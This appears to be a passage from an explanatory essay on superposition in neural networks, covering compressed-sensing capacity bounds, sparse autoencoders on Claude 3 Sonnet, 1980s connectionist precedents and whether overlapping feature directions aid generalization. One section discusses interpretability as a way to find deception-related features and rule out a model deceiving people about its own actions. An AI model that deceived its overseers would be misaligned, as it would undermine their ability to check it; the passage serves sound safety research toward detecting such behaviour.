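For nonlinear readout, an answer comes from *compressed sensing*, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Suppose that at most k of the n features are present and we know all their directions. Many lists of strengths would produce the same activation vector, so we choose the list with the smallest total, ignoring signs. With suitable directions, which random choice usually provides, this recovers the true list exactly when the number of dimensions is of the order of

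k log(n/k)

The pentagon has too few dimensions for this. If features 1 and 3 each had a strength of 1, the method would choose feature 2 instead, because its strength of 0.618 is less than their total of 2.

Finding the smallest list takes a nonlinear procedure, but a unit in the next layer can take only one weighted sum. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions suffice if a linear readout must recover every feature to within an error ε. The simplest approach is to keep the inner product between any two directions below ε/k, so that even if k features all interfere with the same sign, their total effect on another feature's readout is below ε. Random directions achieve this with on the order of k² log n dimensions. They also proved that no choice of directions and readouts can do much better, and that adding a bias and an activation function to each readout does not help much.

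Both results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition hypothesis. They differ in how many features can be present together. If k doubles, a nonlinear readout needs about twice as many dimensions, while a linear one needs about four times as many.

The linear result is a guarantee for the worst case. It must hold for every possible set of k features, including sets whose interference all happens to add up. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead considers a typical input. If the directions are random and independent of which features are present, some interference is positive and some negative, and much of it cancels. Without other noise, a linear readout then stays within the error ε for all n features, except with probability δ, if

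d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For a million features, ten of them present, with an error limit of ½ and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,530 dimensions. Another million features would add only about 55 dimensions, whereas doubling the number present would double the total. The simple way to guarantee success for every set of ten is to keep all inner products below 0.05, for which the same kind of calculation with random directions gives about 26,000 dimensions.

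| Readout | Inputs covered | Order of the number of dimensions that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | every set of k features | k log(n/k) |
| Linear | every set of k features | k² log n |
| Linear | a typical set, with random directions | k log n |

Vompa's result makes linear readout look much more practical, but it relies on a strong assumption about the directions. Training does not produce random directions, and features that often occur together may have related ones. All three results also assume that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. They show that a network could store a very large number of features this way, but not whether any language model does.

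### Finding the directions from the activations

The theorems assume that we know the feature directions, but a researcher studying a trained network has only its activations and must infer both the directions and the strengths from them. This problem is called *dictionary learning*. Under superposition, the researcher can't simply find one direction, remove it and look for the next, because removing a direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

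A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector of readout weights and bᵢ is a bias. The decoder then adds up the corresponding directions dᵢ, along with a constant vector c, to reconstruct the activations:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

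In the version used by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Multiplying each strength by the length of its feature's direction prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by using small strengths and long directions.

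The penalty supplies the assumption that a change of basis lacked. If the dictionary contains all three animals, a rabbit at (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, in units of λ. Half a cat and half a dog would give the same reconstruction, but their directions each have length √2, so their total penalty is about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors the rabbit, even if the picture actually contains a faint cat and a faint dog.

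Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published their study in May 2024 and released it again as a preprint in 2026. Sparse autoencoders had already found interpretable features in small language models, but it was unclear whether they would work on a large commercial one. The team recorded activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current model, and trained three autoencoders on these activations, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

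On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Some features were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. These made up about 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million working features.

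One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had seen only activations from text. Others responded to errors in computer code, sarcasm, flattery and deception. The team tested interpretations in two ways. They checked whether the concept was reliably present when the feature was active, partly by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages on a four-point scale. They also checked whether changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature shifted the model's output towards the topic of the bridge. Changing features related to deception, bias and the pursuit of power also affected its output in ways that matched their interpretations.

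The interventions are the strongest part of the study because they show that at least some of these directions affect the model's behaviour, though not that the dictionary as a whole matches the model's own features. The team looked most closely at features with straightforward interpretations, and acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to measure how faithfully the dictionary captured the model's computations.

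Since then, other groups have improved the method. The penalty on total strength makes the autoencoder underestimate features that are clearly present, and newer designs avoid this by using learned thresholds or keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. OpenAI researchers applied the second kind of design to GPT-4, and others have released dictionaries for openly available models such as Gemma and Llama. But Barez and colleagues report that better scores for reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably make the features more useful. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

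A related method is meant to replace part of a model's computation with sparse features. A version of an 18-layer language model that relied entirely on these replacements gave the same most likely next word as the original for only about half of the test prompts. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Dictionary learning can find interpretable features even in a network without superposition, so finding such features does not confirm the hypothesis.

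Vompa suggests that dictionaries may also miss features because the encoder is too simple. A standard encoder takes one weighted sum per feature and applies a threshold, so it has roughly the limits of a linear readout. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, has many layers and could in principle use the nonlinear procedures of compressed sensing. It could therefore pack features more densely than the autoencoder can separate. Vompa proposes an encoder that corrects its estimates over several steps, but it is unknown whether language models use such dense codes.

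### What a complete list would allow

Elhage and colleagues wanted to find feature directions partly for safety. Behavioural tests can show that a model deceives people in some situation, but they cannot cover every situation in which it might. If researchers had a list of all the model's features and knew how they interact, they could try to establish that the model has no mechanism for a certain kind of behaviour. Such a list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

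Elhage and colleagues expect a capable model to have features for deception, because a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. The simplest claim, that a model has no feature for deception, would therefore be less realistic than the claim that none of its deception-related features takes part in certain computations, such as those that produce the model's answers about its own actions.

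Ruling out a behaviour in this way requires researchers to find every relevant feature and to know that they have, since a single missing feature could be the one that matters. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were incomplete, and the rarer a concept was in the data, the larger the dictionary had to be before it contained a feature for that concept. An incomplete dictionary can still be enough for steering the model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, which requires only one correct direction.

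## How far the PDP work anticipated superposition

The working memory in Touretzky and Hinton's 1988 model used 2,000 units to represent 15,625 possible letter triples. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent more features than they had dimensions. Whether the earlier work anticipated the later depends on what we mean by "distributed" and "superposition", since writers have used both words for several different things. If superposition only means representing more items than there are units, the idea was already 34 years old in 2022.

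### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared four ways in which on-off neurons could represent sixteen objects (four shapes in four colours). His names for the codes, from "local" to "highly distributed", suggest a single scale. In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Chris Olah used the same example to argue that the codes differ in two separate ways. He calls one *composition*, which means representing an object by combining independent features such as a colour and a shape. The other is superposition, in the sense used in the 2022 paper, which Olah co-wrote.

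| Code | Units | Pattern for a green square | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one unit, reserved for green squares | neither |
| Semi-local | 8 | the unit for green and the unit for square | composition |
| Semi-distributed | fewer than 8 | two units that together mean green and two that together mean square | both |
| Highly distributed | 4 | a pattern over all four units, like a four-digit binary number | superposition |

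Olah also sets aside codes that look distributed only because their features do not line up with the units. The cat and dog code is an example, since rotating the axes makes it local.

The codes also differ in what a later unit can detect with one weighted sum and a threshold. With the local code, it can detect any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. It cannot detect that set with the semi-local code. A black circle and a white triangle between them activate the units for black, white, circle and triangle once each, and so do a black triangle and a white circle. The later unit's weighted sums therefore add up to the same total for each pair, so they cannot be above the threshold for both objects in one pair and below it for both objects in the other.

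In 1986, Hinton and colleagues described a tiny vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. A unit that adds up evidence from single letters cannot separate the words from the non-words. They solved the problem with units for the letter pairs "wi" and "le", so they knew that adding up evidence from single letters was not always enough.

Olah also warns that a successful linear probe does not establish that a network represents objects by composition. A probe can find "red" in the local code by adding up the four units for red objects, even though the code has no separate feature for red.

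### Competing for the same patterns

Olah mainly argues that composition and superposition compete. A group of m on-off units has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the network needs a different pattern for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, so n cannot be greater than m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and the network can represent nearly 2ᵐ of them, although it needs a nonlinearity to retrieve them.

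On this view, it is misleading to present distributed representations as offering both generalization and more features than neurons. Generalization comes from composition, because whatever a network learns about green applies to every green shape. The extra capacity comes from superposition. The more a network uses composition, the less room it has for superposition, and vice versa.

Olah himself points out an exception to this argument. If features are sparse, most combinations hardly ever occur, so their patterns are free for other uses. For example, 20 units have 1,048,576 patterns. Suppose each combination that can occur, including the empty one, gets its own pattern. The units can then represent 20 features if any combination is allowed, 42 if at most five features can be present at once, 1,447 if at most two can, and 1,048,575 if at most one can. These are upper limits, because a simple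 readout can't always use the difference between two patterns.

The exception is larger than it appears from Thorpe's example. The highly distributed code can represent colour and shape independently, although Olah treats it as a code without composition, in which each coloured shape is an unrelated item. We could use two of its four units for colour and the other two for shape. Let the units take the values +1 and −1, and let the four colours be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The inner product of a colour's pattern with itself is 2, and with the other three patterns it is 0, 0 and −2. A threshold of 1 therefore identifies every colour, whatever the shape, and the same method works for shapes. This code represents the sixteen objects with four units, as few as Thorpe's most compact code.

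The code does not refute the trade-off, because each object has only one colour. If an object could have two colours at once and their patterns were added, opposite colours would cancel. The code also represents only eight features (four colours and four shapes) in four dimensions, whereas Olah counts sixteen in the highly distributed code. The trade-off depends on how many features can be present together, not on whether the objects have parts. Elhage and colleagues give two biological examples. Visual neurons that encode spatial frequency must be able to represent white noise, which contains every frequency at once, so they cannot use superposition without interference. A motor system that reaches for one of several widely separated targets represents only one target at a time, so it can use a lot of superposition.

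The example also shows that a code can represent more items than it has units without superposition in the modern sense. The semi-local code represents sixteen objects with eight units by composition alone. Hinton's family-tree network learned to represent 24 people with six units, mainly by combining features such as nationality and generation. The word-set units are a better precedent, because there were more words than units and words could share a unit without sharing any part of their meanings.

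Olah did not claim that his distinction between composition and superposition was new, and he asked readers for earlier work that drew it. Rosenfeld and Touretzky had drawn nearly the same distinction in 1988. In what they call a feature-based representation, each unit stands for a semantic feature, a concept is an intersection of features, and some kinds of generalization arise automatically. In their own symbol memories, only the whole pattern has a meaning, and similarity between two patterns is generally undesirable because it carries no information about the symbols. They did not argue, however, that composition and superposition compete for capacity.

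### Three meanings of superposition

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made superposition the defining property of distribution. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he observed that researchers claimed to find distributed representations in many places but had never given a general account of distribution. He defined it as "semantic superposition", in which the same resources represent many contents, and returned to the question in a 1991 chapter, "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" According to Dawson's LibreTexts section, van Gelder thought this property excluded many kinds of representation but covered "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution", including cases from psychology, neuroscience and optics. Dawson adds that even if the definition is right, it does not always separate connectionist representations from classical ones, for instance when concepts are collections of features.

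Connectionism had a theory of superposition three decades before *Toy Models of Superposition*, but it defined the term differently. Van Gelder's definition requires only shared resources, so it counts the animals in the cat and dog code as superposed. Elhage and colleagues also require more features than dimensions, which is not the case in that code.

*Distributed vs. local representation*, a later entry by van Gelder, mentions two ways for contents to share a representation. A single pattern can represent several items, and a single set of weights can represent many associations. The modern meaning of superposition is distinct from both.

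Superposed storage keeps many associations in the same weights. Most of the PDP group's work on memory and learning is of this kind, including the memory that completes partial patterns, the word-meaning simulation, the family-tree network and the network for English past tenses. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins's memory of 1969 is an earlier example. In *Superpositional connectionism*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that connectionism also creates and superposes whole systems of representations, and that distribution and statistical learning alone do not capture what is important about it. He expects the effects to be clearest during learning and when a network trains on further tasks. The word-meaning simulation fits this description because retraining it on some words restored others, although it had no more words than word-set units.

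Elhage and colleagues cite research by Cheung and colleagues on whether one set of parameters can hold several independent models, and describe it as a slightly different idea from their own.

In some connectionist memories, several patterns are active at once over the same units. Touretzky and Hinton's memory for letter triples is one example. Rosenfeld and Touretzky, who analyzed such memories, distinguish them from John Hopfield's networks, which store patterns in their weights and settle into one stored item at a time. In their view, the main advantage of a coarse-coded memory is that it represents several items simultaneously.

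The phrase "superposition catastrophe" describes a failure of this kind. Von der Malsburg (1995), in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, credits the phrase to his own 1987 chapter and illustrates the failure with an example by Frank Rosenblatt. One neuron responds to a triangle anywhere in the visual field, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half responds when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. If a triangle is in the upper half and a square is in the lower half, all four neurons are active and the output neuron responds wrongly. Von der Malsburg writes that the feature cells of the objects "fuse into one indistinct whole".

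This network has four neurons, one for each of its four features. The catastrophe therefore occurs without superposition in the modern sense, and giving every feature its own dimension would not prevent it.

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean having more feature directions than dimensions. The word-set calculation comes closest to this among the works of the 1980s. Coarse coding of a single dot is similar, since it distinguishes far more positions than it has units. The memory for letter triples also has more patterns than units, although its purpose was to hold several patterns at once.

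Even these cases combine patterns differently from the modern one. In Touretzky and Hinton's memory, a unit shared by two stored triples was on, just as it would have been for either triple alone. If the memory had added the patterns, the shared unit would have had a value of 2, and each triple could have been present to a different degree. Smolensky wrote activity as a weighted sum of patterns, but his change of basis allowed no more patterns than units. The PDP volumes and the papers that followed thus contained both parts of the modern hypothesis, weighted sums and more patterns than units, but in separate places.

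### The conditions of 1986 and 2022

The older schemes also worked under conditions much like those of the toy networks. The table compares two of them, the word-set calculation by Hinton and colleagues and the memory for letter triples, with the toy network that arranges its features in a pentagon.

| Condition | Word-set units, 1986 | Letter triples, 1988 | Toy network, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
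| More items than units | 10,000 words, 5,000 units | 15,625 triples, 2,000 units | 5 features, 2 dimensions |
| Sparsity | each element of meaning occurs in few words | few triples are in memory at once | each feature is rarely present |
| Removal of interference | threshold just below the number of active word-set units | cut-off at 75 per cent of a triple's units | negative bias and ReLU |
| Source of the patterns | assigned | assigned at random | learned |
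| Items at one time | one | several | usually none or one, sometimes more |

The entries for sparsity refer to different things. In the word-set network, only one word is present at a time, and the network's output, the elements of meaning, has to be sparse. In the other two cases, sparsity applies to the items that share the units. The coarse coding of dots matches the modern condition more closely, because it fails when too many dots are present together.

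The thresholds remove interference in all three schemes, but the older schemes produce more of it. On-off patterns have no negative entries, so their overlaps can only add false support. With 200 words in each set and an element of meaning that occurs in one word in a hundred, an incorrect element receives support from about 86 of the 100 active units on average, and the threshold has to distinguish this from the 100 that support a correct element. In the pentagon, the largest false input is only 31 per cent of the correct one. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to produce negative interference where possible, because the ReLU removes it. The variant of the word-set scheme in which units turn off elements of meaning also uses negative input to remove errors.

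The closest correspondence is in the mathematics of capacity. If we solve Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula for the number of units, it becomes

N ≈ 2.72 k ln(α/P)

where k is the number of items present, α is the number of possible items and P is the permitted chance of a ghost. Vompa's 2026 formula for reading features with a weighted sum also multiplies k by the logarithm of the number of possible items divided by the permitted chance of failure. Both assume random patterns and a typical set of items. For a million possible items, ten of them present, and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the 1988 formula gives about 500 units, while Vompa's gives about 1,530 dimensions if the permitted error is ½. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the older memory records only whether an item is present and its test fails if a single unit does. But the central result, that the number of possible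 items can grow exponentially with the number of units if few are present together, was in print in 1988.

The exponential growth depends on holding k, the number of features present at once, fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature instead has a fixed probability of being present, adding features also increases the number present at once. Their limit on the number of features then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, with a larger constant of proportionality when features are sparser.

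### What the modern authors said about their predecessors

Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to compressed sensing and to distributed, dense and population codes, and did not present it as a new idea. The earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they knew of was Arora and colleagues' work on words with several senses. If they meant the word "superposition", van Gelder's 1991 chapter used it earlier. If they meant sums of sparse feature vectors that outnumber the dimensions, the statement is much easier to defend, because none of the PDP texts combines all of these elements.

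"Toy Models of Superposition" also says that it differs from the neuroscience its authors had read by treating the chance of features occurring together as central. This does not set it apart from connectionism, since Rosenfeld and Touretzky define capacity by the number of symbols present together and recommend coarse coding only when this number is much smaller than the number of units.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some influential early works used "distributed" mainly to mean that independent features have independent representations, while others used it to mean something like superposition. The 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues contains both kinds of representation. Its account of apes and onions relies on shared microfeatures, which is the first kind, also called composition, and its word-set units are a case of superposition.

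Templeton and colleagues describe superposition as a subtype of distributed representation in their study of Claude 3 Sonnet. This fits most cases and explains how a code can be distributed without superposition, but it is not quite exact under the 1986 definition. Two features that share one unit as opposite directions are in superposition, but neither is a pattern over many units.

### What training added

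In the 1980s schemes that had more patterns than units, researchers chose the patterns or drew them at random. The PDP group also trained networks, but did not ask whether training would produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues could answer this question with the toy networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" because they had chosen the features themselves. Researchers at several other organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, reproduced some of the main results.

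The phase change was also new. Rosenfeld and Touretzky knew that coarse coding stops helping when many symbols are present at once, but in their analysis the best pattern size changes gradually with the number of symbols.

The boundaries between the toy networks' arrangements are less tidy than they appeared in the first diagrams. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, leaving out the biases. He found another arrangement, in which both features have almost the same direction and the network records little more than their total. If the features are equally important, this arrangement has the same average error as keeping one feature and always guessing the average for the other, so it also has a lower error than using opposite directions when each feature is present with a probability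 above 4/7. McGrath also found that some changes in the weights are gradual, which explains a blurred region in the diagram. Redwood's researchers reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky's computer search for patterns with limited overlap partly anticipated the geometry of superposition. In the toy networks, training itself spreads the features out. Elhage and colleagues compare the result with the Thomson problem, the problem of how mutually repelling particles arrange themselves on a sphere.

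The arrangement also depends on the data, unlike random patterns. In the pentagon, making one feature more frequent pushes the other four away from it, and making it rarer lets them move closer. If it becomes rare enough, the network stops representing it and rearranges the other four as two opposite pairs. Networks often make features orthogonal when they tend to occur together.

However, training does not reliably find these arrangements. When the networks had only two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each one several times and keep the version with the smallest error. They expect superposition to occur in real networks but are much less certain that the geometry does.

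## Does overlap between representations help or harm?

Elhage and colleagues treat overlap between feature directions as harmful but tolerable when features are sparse. In their view, a network with enough dimensions would do better without it. Hinton and colleagues wanted patterns to overlap so that what a network learned about chimpanzees would carry over to gorillas. They knew that orthogonal patterns would prevent interference altogether, but rejected them because they would also prevent this generalization.

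These positions are compatible because they concern different vectors. The modern claim is about the directions for features, while the 1986 claim is about the patterns for whole items, each of which has many features. The patterns for two items that share features can overlap even if all the feature directions are orthogonal.

### Two animals with two features in common

Suppose that cats are furry, have four legs and purr, while dogs are furry, have four legs and bark. If each of the four features has its own unit, the patterns are

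cat = (1, 1, 1, 0) and dog = (1, 1, 0, 1)

The feature directions are orthogonal, so a readout for purring gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The vectors for the two animals still overlap, with an inner product of 2 and a cosine similarity of ⅔.

Now the network learns that cats can catch ringworm. The output unit for this fact starts with weights of zero. Training adds a third of the cat pattern to these weights, which brings the output for cats to 1. The output for dogs rises to ⅔, because dogs also have fur and four legs. The network has generalized from cats to dogs without any interference between features. The microfeatures of 1986 work the same way, because each has its own unit, which makes their directions orthogonal.

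Suppose instead that the network is short of dimensions and represents purring and barking by directions whose inner product is 0.3. The purring readout for a dog is then wrongly 0.3, and the ringworm output for dogs rises from 0.67 to 0.77. This extra generalization is justified only if animals that purr and animals that bark have more in common than fur and legs. If the overlap arose for an unrelated reason, the extra 0.1 is noise.

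The real disagreement is therefore about whether related features should have overlapping directions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons for overlap. In incidental interference, unrelated features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, features share dimensions because the relation between them matters.

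### When interference adds to the signal

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) looked for useful overlap in a setting where they knew all the features. They divided Wikipedia text into samples of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each word is a feature, with a value of 1 if it appears in the sample and 0 otherwise. A network like the toy models of 2022 compresses these values into a few hundred dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. The features are as simple as those in the toy models, but their correlations come from real text.

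*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with at least one other and some decoder can recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover it, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can. For example, two independent features are in non-linear superposition if they share one dimension as opposite directions. The paper explains that a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variance of both features if they are rare enough, whereas the best linear decoder recovers only half.

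Linear superposition may seem impossible, because weighted sums cannot recover more features than there are dimensions. But this limit applies only when the features can vary independently. Suppose a network represents "cat", "dog" and "pet", and the strength of "pet" is always the sum of the other two. All three fit in two dimensions if the directions for cat and dog are 120 degrees apart, the direction for pet lies halfway between them, and each has a squared length of ⅔. The inner product of pet with either animal is then ⅓, and that of cat with dog is −⅓. For a single cat, the strengths are 1, 0 and 1, and the readouts are

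cat: ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = 1

dog: −⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = 0

pet: ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1 = 1

All three readouts are correct without a ReLU. A third of the cat readout comes from the pet feature, so interference supplies part of the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*. It depends on the correlation between the cat and pet features. For a wildcat, which is a cat but not a pet, the same readouts would be ⅔, −⅓ and ⅓, so the network would partly misclassify it as a pet.

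More generally, if the data vary in no more dimensions than the network has, the best linear network receives interference on feature i equal to

(1 − |Wᵢ|²) xᵢ

where xᵢ is the feature's strength and Wᵢ its direction. The interference is then always proportional to the feature itself, and it is zero when the feature is absent. Real text only approximately meets this condition. The remaining interference is noise, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of it.

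This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to the number of dimensions, which is 2 in the example. In a network that relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, they add up to about the number of features. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours constructive interference. Strong compression also favours it.

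Prieto and colleagues tested how compression affects 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in the same circle as a linear network did. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature an orthogonal direction. For reconstruction, then, constructive interference helps when there are too few dimensions, but orthogonal directions are better when there are enough.

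The word "Beatles" shows how overlap helps in the networks trained on text. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real samples, the network recovered more than half of its variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of samples containing the word. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false reading. The process resembles the PDP group's memory, which fills in a missing item from the items that usually appear with it.

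Non-linear superposition was still much more common than linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, and more than half the vocabulary was in neither group. Even badly reconstructed words lay near words with related meanings, so a word's closeness to related words does not show that the network represents it accurately.

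Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to list, at each position, the words that had appeared so far, and again found clusters of related words and a circle of months. They did not test a pretrained language model. Because the transformer's task also uses bags of words, the result is weak evidence about models that learn to predict the next word. The account could explain the similar clusters researchers have found in large language models, but that remains to be tested.

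These experiments support part of the 1986 claim by showing that overlap between related features can be useful. However, the measured benefit was better reconstruction of words that were present, while Hinton and colleagues were concerned with applying a new fact to similar cases.

Features can also overlap because they cannot occur together. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a toy network with 12 dimensions on two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature from each group present at a time. Features in the same group overlapped, while features in different groups, which could occur together, were orthogonal. The features for "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" might therefore overlap because the words often appear in the same texts, or because no animal is both.

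### Related meanings in language models

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, quote the 1986 claim about generalization and argue that language models use overlap to encode relations between features. They studied 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a single direction. They then compared these directions with ratings of 360 words by 1,750 people in the United States.

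The closer two directions were, the more strongly people's ratings on the two scales tended to correlate. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variance among the 32 directions in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and more than 33 per cent in one with 70 billion. For orthogonal directions, the figure would have been about 9 per cent.

Kozlowski and Boutyline also intervened in the models by adding the direction for one scale to a word's activations, then asking the model to place the word on another scale. The cosine between the two directions strongly predicted the size and sign of the change. This is closer to the generalization described in 1986 than reconstruction is, because changing one property of a word also changes related properties, broadly in line with human associations.

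However, the result doesn't show that the model's most basic features overlap. The directions for "beautiful" and "good" may both contain a finer feature, such as "pleasant", just as the cat and dog patterns both contain "furry". Averaging over ten pairs of words makes this more likely. The experiment therefore supports the 1986 claim about items but can't settle the dispute about features.

Overlap between related features can also be harmful. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) describes features learned from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple objects. The directions for different colours overlapped, as did those for "shiny" and "metal", which often occur together. Their inner products were about 0.15, well above the level for random directions. Positive overlaps add up instead of cancelling when a network combines features. The combinations broke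 down earlier than with random directions.

### The same features with different overlaps

The overlaps also affect how similar two networks appear. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) examined three standard measures of this similarity. The first, representational similarity analysis, calculates how similar a network's activation vectors are for every pair of inputs, then correlates these similarities with the other network's. The second, centred kernel alignment, gives nearly the same score under their assumptions. The third uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's.

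If a network stores the feature strengths z as the activation vector Wz, the inner product of its activations for two inputs is

(Wz) · (Wz′) = zᵀ(WᵀW)z′

The table WᵀW contains the inner products between all the feature directions. Liu and colleagues proved that the first two measures approximately compare these tables, so two networks with the same features get a low score if their features overlap differently. If each network's feature directions are random and chosen independently, the expected score is roughly m/n, where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features, as long as m is much smaller than n. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, their more exact formula gives about 0.09, where a perfect score is 1.

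The measures can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. By the same kind of calculation, two networks with 400 dimensions that share 800 of their 1,000 features score about 0.23, while two networks with 200 dimensions that share all 1,000 score about 0.17.

Liu and colleagues then compared features instead of raw activations. In simulations with enough dimensions for compressed sensing, autoencoders trained with the true features brought the score close to 1, and autoencoders trained only on the activations achieved much of that improvement. For the pretrained image models DINO and CLIP, one model's recovered features usually predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers trained the autoencoders to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features, which favours this outcome.

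The differences that Liu and colleagues want to remove are important for the 1986 claim. The inner products between activation vectors determine how learning spreads from one input to another, so two networks with the same features may generalize differently if a later layer learns from their raw activations. These differences are only noise in Liu and colleagues' theory because it assumes that features are uncorrelated and that the directions in one network are independent of those in another. Their result shows how much tolerated overlap can distort similarity, but it does not test whether overlap can be useful.

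The assumption that directions are independent can fail badly when the data are correlated. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers from different starting points and measured the correlation between their tables of overlaps. The average correlation was about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. The high similarity between separately trained networks suggests that the overlaps reflected the data.

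In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) regard overlap mainly as an obstacle to interpretation. They start from Smolensky's (1990) definition, in which the representation of two things together is the sum of their separate representations. In an image model, they found that the activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball were close to the sum of the activations for separate pictures of each. They argue that trained classifiers represent the underlying features up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then separate the features.

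Separating features in this way can still allow generalization. If sparse coding recovers "furry", "four legs", "purrs" and "barks", the feature lists for cat and dog still share two entries. But if it recovers "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" as single features, their lists share nothing, and only the angle between the two directions shows that they are related. A researcher who keeps the lists and ignores the angles would lose the information that supports generalization in the 1986 account.

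### Telling useful overlap from tolerated noise

The angle between two directions is not enough to decide whether their overlap matters. Garg and colleagues proved that different features can have almost the same direction and still be readable, unless the directions and readouts must all have lengths near 1. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, also take into account how a network uses its features. Their measure of *effective interference* is

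I = ρπM

where ρ is the inner product of the two directions, π is how often the features are active together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. If the features never occur together, I is zero however close their directions are. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive, but they warn that the sign alone doesn't show whether the interaction reduces error.

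Shi and colleagues describe a more direct measure, the superposition benefit, which compares a network's reconstruction with that of the best orthogonal representation of the same width. It shows whether overlap helps on balance, but not whether the overlap itself carries useful information. An orthogonal representation has to leave out every feature for which it has no dimension, so an overlapping one can give a better reconstruction even when all the interference is noise. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) likewise derives that, for independent, rarely active features, storing a few more features than there are dimensions helps much more than the interference harms.

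A better experiment would give the network enough dimensions for every feature and a task that requires correct answers about new cases. The two views then make different predictions.

| Change to the network | If overlap is tolerated noise | If overlap is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Add dimensions until every feature can have its own | Overlap disappears | Related features still overlap |
| Force all feature directions in the wider network to be orthogonal | Accuracy on new cases stays the same or improves | Accuracy on new cases falls |
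| Teach the network a new fact about one feature | The fact spreads to related and unrelated features alike | The fact spreads mainly to features for which it is true |

Prieto and colleagues got the first result in the "noise" column using 12 artificial features, but their network only had to reconstruct its input, so it gained nothing from generalizing. In the second test, the experimenter would also have to stop later layers from rebuilding the overlap.

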